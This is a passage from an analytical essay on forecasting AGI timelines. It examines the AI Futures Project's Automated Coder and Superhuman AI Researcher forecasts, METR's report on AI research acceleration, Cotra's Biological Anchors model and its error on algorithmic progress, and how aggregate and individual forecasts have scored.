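The speed-up needed for Automated Coder makes little difference to the date, though it looks like the hardest input to estimate because nobody has seen it. Using 32x, the median from the group's full model, adds less than four months. Ruth wouldn't have learned from the date alone that the other two inputs matter more and are a better use of her reading time.

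To estimate how much AI currently speeds up coding, Kokotajlo had to reconcile sources that disagree widely. A METR experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4x. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and Kokotajlo assumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

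The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, those results mean AI's contribution was doubling about every two months. But the newest model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-run trend for Anthropic's models, and correcting for that gives the three-and-a-half-month figure. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't change the doubling time if they exaggerate by the same factor each time. Doubts from two researchers, Greenblatt and Lifland, helped persuade Kokotajlo to use five months instead, which pushed his date back by about six months.

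Greenblatt's judgement therefore affects two of Kokotajlo's three inputs. Cotra also defers to Greenblatt, so averaging her forecast with Kokotajlo's would count some of Greenblatt's opinions twice.

In the group's full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding and speeds up AI research. The group can also anchor that model in two other ways, using either the revenue of the leading AI company or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods and, despite trying not to look at the results first, may have leaned towards the dates they already believed.

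The three forecasters shared a model but disagreed about when Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed much more about how late it might come. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland had moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% because it felt overconfident to him.

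Their dates have also moved a lot over time. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 by November, partly because the group corrected its model. The next revision, reported in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of measurements, such as METR's results for new AI models. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, a plain exponential trend would reach a one-year horizon about six months before a three-year one.

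### The November 2026 update

The group made its largest revision less than three months after the August forecast, mainly because of one report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff had spent 11 weeks on the question, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

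Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts into 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone was now the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. By November 10, every author thought it would probably happen during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

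They estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures from its full model that matched the new figure. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

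The February date deserves less weight than the others. When something happens that a model had given a 4% chance, it is a reason to trust the model less, as well as a reason to look at the few simulations that got it right. Suppose Ruth had been 80% confident in the model, and had kept 20% for some unknown alternative that gave this much acceleration a 40% chance. Her confidence in the model should now be

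$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.4} \approx 0.29$$

Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion and warned that they had written the update quickly. One of their simpler methods avoids the problem by extrapolating from Anthropic's record of how much AI has automated its research. This method gives a date of late 2027, but it depends on Anthropic rating its own work correctly.

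All of these forecasts depend heavily on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. The published part leaves a lot of room for doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. The 80% share is even harder to check because, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was behind most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the full report.

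An outsider with a model can at least test whether the published numbers fit together, as Cotra did. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If overall progress doubles and only software has sped up, software must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times once she allows for uncertainty about AI's share. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power has grown no faster than usual, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raised her estimate of the labour speed-up to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12.

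The match is encouraging, but both estimates rely on information from Anthropic. METR used the company's internal data, including staff surveys, and the 12 is the staff's own estimate. Cotra and the AI Futures Project also didn't reach their conclusions independently. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. For anyone worried about information cascades, their two warnings, published four days apart, count as little more than one.

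Their inferences are more independent than their evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report and reached a different number, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He thought many people making large revisions were catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was speeding up.

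The report surprised Greenblatt, among others. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. His forecast and Kokotajlo's August adjustment to the doubling time concerned different quantities, but both erred in the same direction if METR is right. Without that adjustment, Kokotajlo's three-input model would already have given November 2027 for Automated Coder.

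## Have aggregates or individual models been more accurate?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but older forecasts relied on claims about the years since they were made, and people have checked some of those claims. The individual model with the longest record is Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Many people adopted its forecast, and Cotra was one of the two most common answers in Clarke's 2022 survey. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called her method the best available for a best guess.

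### How Cotra got to 2052

Cotra estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander went through her steps in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

She started from an estimate that the human brain does $10^{15}$ basic operations per second, give or take a factor of 100. She assumed AI would be ten times less efficient, so it would need $10^{16}$. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. She used the way earlier neural networks had scaled to estimate that training would take $10^{30}$, $10^{33}$ or $10^{36}$ operations, depending on whether the AI had to wait minutes, hours or years to find out if something it tried had worked. She also used three stranger estimates: the computation in a human childhood ($10^{24}$),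 the computation in all of animal evolution ($10^{41}$), and a figure based on the size of the human genome ($10^{33}$). She gave these six estimates a combined probability of 90% and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations, so a training run of $10^{33}$ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when the falling cost of training it meets the rising budget. Across all the anchors, these assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost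 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's computing power. Computers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was making the same mistake. He argued that the amount of computation AGI needs depends on how much people know about building minds, and that we know almost nothing about that relationship. He also expected AI earlier than she did, because he thought researchers would probably find a better approach before the brute-force one became affordable.

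Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the Biological Anchors report was meant to put rough bounds on the date of transformative AI. He reasoned that once someone can afford the brute-force route, someone has probably already succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. His own median was about 2060, but he knew several people whose medians, based on the same analysis, were 15 years away or less. Someone who said they deferred to Biological Anchors could therefore have meant almost any date from the mid-2030s to 2060.

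Alexander concluded in 2022 that the report had barely changed his mind, because its date fell between the Metaculus forecast and a survey of AI researchers, and he already believed roughly the average of those two. When he changed the inputs, the median moved only to about 2065, which made the result look robust.

### The input that spoiled the date

Alexander revisited Cotra's report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using five years of data from Epoch AI. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computation had held up well, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%.

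A short calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations. If effective computation grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(10^{12})}{\log_{10} g} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

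Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6 times a year and a wait of 22 years. The measured rate was 10.7 times a year, which gives a wait of 12 years. Correcting only the input for algorithms shortens the wait to 13 years, while correcting only the input for the amount of computation shortens it to 18. Cotra's full model gave a later date than this shortcut, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gives 2030 when it uses the measured rates.

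Alexander's 2022 test had missed the problem. The fastest algorithmic progress he tried was about 59% a year, and most of his other changes pushed the date later. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She based her estimate mostly on one paper about image recognition, and adjusted it towards slower progress. Image recognition was a poor guide, because algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't used up the easy gains.

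One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had instead led Cotra to a date around 2050, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander doubted this because she had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to use. The commenter replied that in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 through about five other changes, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. That shows she could have chosen different assumptions, but it's hardly evidence that she chose hers because of social pressure.

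Cotra's forecast of 2052 hasn't been proved wrong. When Alexander calls it about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what forecasters believe now, and their beliefs change. In August 2026, for example, Lifland was glad he had overruled his own model, because his forecast of a superhuman coder in 2030 looked more right to him than the model's December 2028. Three months later, his group expected a harder milestone in 2027. The error in Cotra's algorithmic input is much better established, because Epoch AI measured what happened.

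Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of Cotra's error but less right about the reason. Alexander points out that progress has mostly come from scaling up the approach Cotra had in mind. The main surprise came in 2024, when companies began letting AI systems use more computation to think before answering. That may count as the new approach Yudkowsky expected, depending on how large a change he meant.

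### What the groups forecast

Metaculus forecasts have shifted even more than Cotra's. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus users' average estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five in four years, which made the expected date more than 40 years earlier. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025, had moved to 2033 by February 2026, and was back to November 2030 by July.

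FutureSearch notes that if a forecast already takes account of all the evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. One big surprise, such as ChatGPT, can still move a good forecast a long way, but a fall that large seems more likely to mean that the crowd was slow to react.

Metaculus users have also made forecasts that were too early. A separate question asks when a single "weakly general" AI system will pass several tests, such as solving SAT maths problems from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder reported that users had moved their forecast from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. No system had passed all the tests by January 2026, and in July the median forecast was September 2027. The miss may reflect the odd list of tests as much as the pace of AI progress.

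| Group | When asked | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's AGI, a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2048 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | The same | About 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | The same | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
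| Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 50% by 2050 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, as reported in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). Samotsvety doesn't seem to have published a newer group forecast, but Lifland, one of its leaders, now forecasts a far earlier date.

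Wording explains some of the spread. An occupation is just a bundle of tasks, yet the researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and only a 20% chance of automating every occupation by 2079. Some forecasts can't be compared because they don't define their terms. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody can score the prediction fairly.

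The superforecasters and Samotsvety used the same definition, so wording can't explain the gap between their forecasts. Samotsvety's members were more interested in AI and had studied it much more deeply, which could mean that they knew more or that people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to join. They also answered after ChatGPT came out, while the superforecasters answered before. Effort varies too, even within the same panel. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers group 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP in August 2025 and describes his forecasts there as rushed.

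### Eighteen months of results

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

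| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
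| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on the two tests in the table, but he still missed badly. He gives two reasons. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated an early rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is a doubling and so equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

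Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

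Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far. A group surveyed about 2025 overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The group predicted a top score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual top score was 81%.

*AI 2027* made the same mistake on that test. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Its revenue prediction was closer, at $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. But its revenue prediction for September 2026 was too low. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic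 was actually earning about $65 billion.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase came from new data, but the group had also stopped counting some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The estimate also depends heavily on the method used. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. A single figure for pace also leaves out events that didn't happen at all. For example, in the scenario China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

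The scenario showed the course its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so 65% overstates how far off their own forecasts were. On most of these measures, progress was faster than the crowd forecast but slower than in the best-known scenario. Todd's forecasts fell between the two, though progress on FrontierMath was much faster than even Todd forecast.

### What a good score is worth

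Most of these results come from the same burst of fast progress, so they aren't independent tests. If five of ten forecasters with no skill always lean fast and the other five always lean slow, the five who lean fast will take the top five places on nearly every question after 18 months of fast progress. More benchmarks wouldn't help Ruth spot the problem. She would need results from a slow period, and people who leaned fast have often done badly in those. Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2010, and in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own team to build it by 2020.

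Ruth also can't work out from Todd's results how long it will take to reach AGI. The LEAP panel's 2050 median deserves less trust after its members underestimated progress on so many benchmarks. But a forecaster could be wrong about every benchmark and still be right that AGI is far off, if the benchmarks don't measure the remaining obstacles. AI's small effect on jobs and GDP fits that view, but it also fits the view that companies take a few years to adopt new tools, so it is weak evidence either way.

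Crowds have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some of the most consequential areas. Those questions looked hours to years ahead, but AGI is unprecedented and may be decades away. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill fades on other kinds. Researchers don't know this about human superforecasters either.

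Individual modellers' accuracy is also hard to judge because people mostly hear about the ones who turned out to be right. If a hundred people each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about three of them would get all five right and look like experts. FutureSearch's writer says he prefers the forecasters it tracks because he thinks they have the best records. That is a sensible way to choose whom to read, but forecasters' past success overstates how well they will do next when they are chosen for that success.

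The fairest comparison uses forecasts that were already prominent before anyone knew how AI would progress. In 2020, Metaculus users thought AGI was about 50 years away, or around 2070. An earlier survey of 352 AI experts estimated 2062 for AI that outperforms people at every task, and Cotra's report estimated 2052. The three definitions differ, and this compares only one model with two aggregates. But if AI meets all three definitions before 2050, Cotra's model will have been the closest, even though its worst input was off by a factor of more than six.
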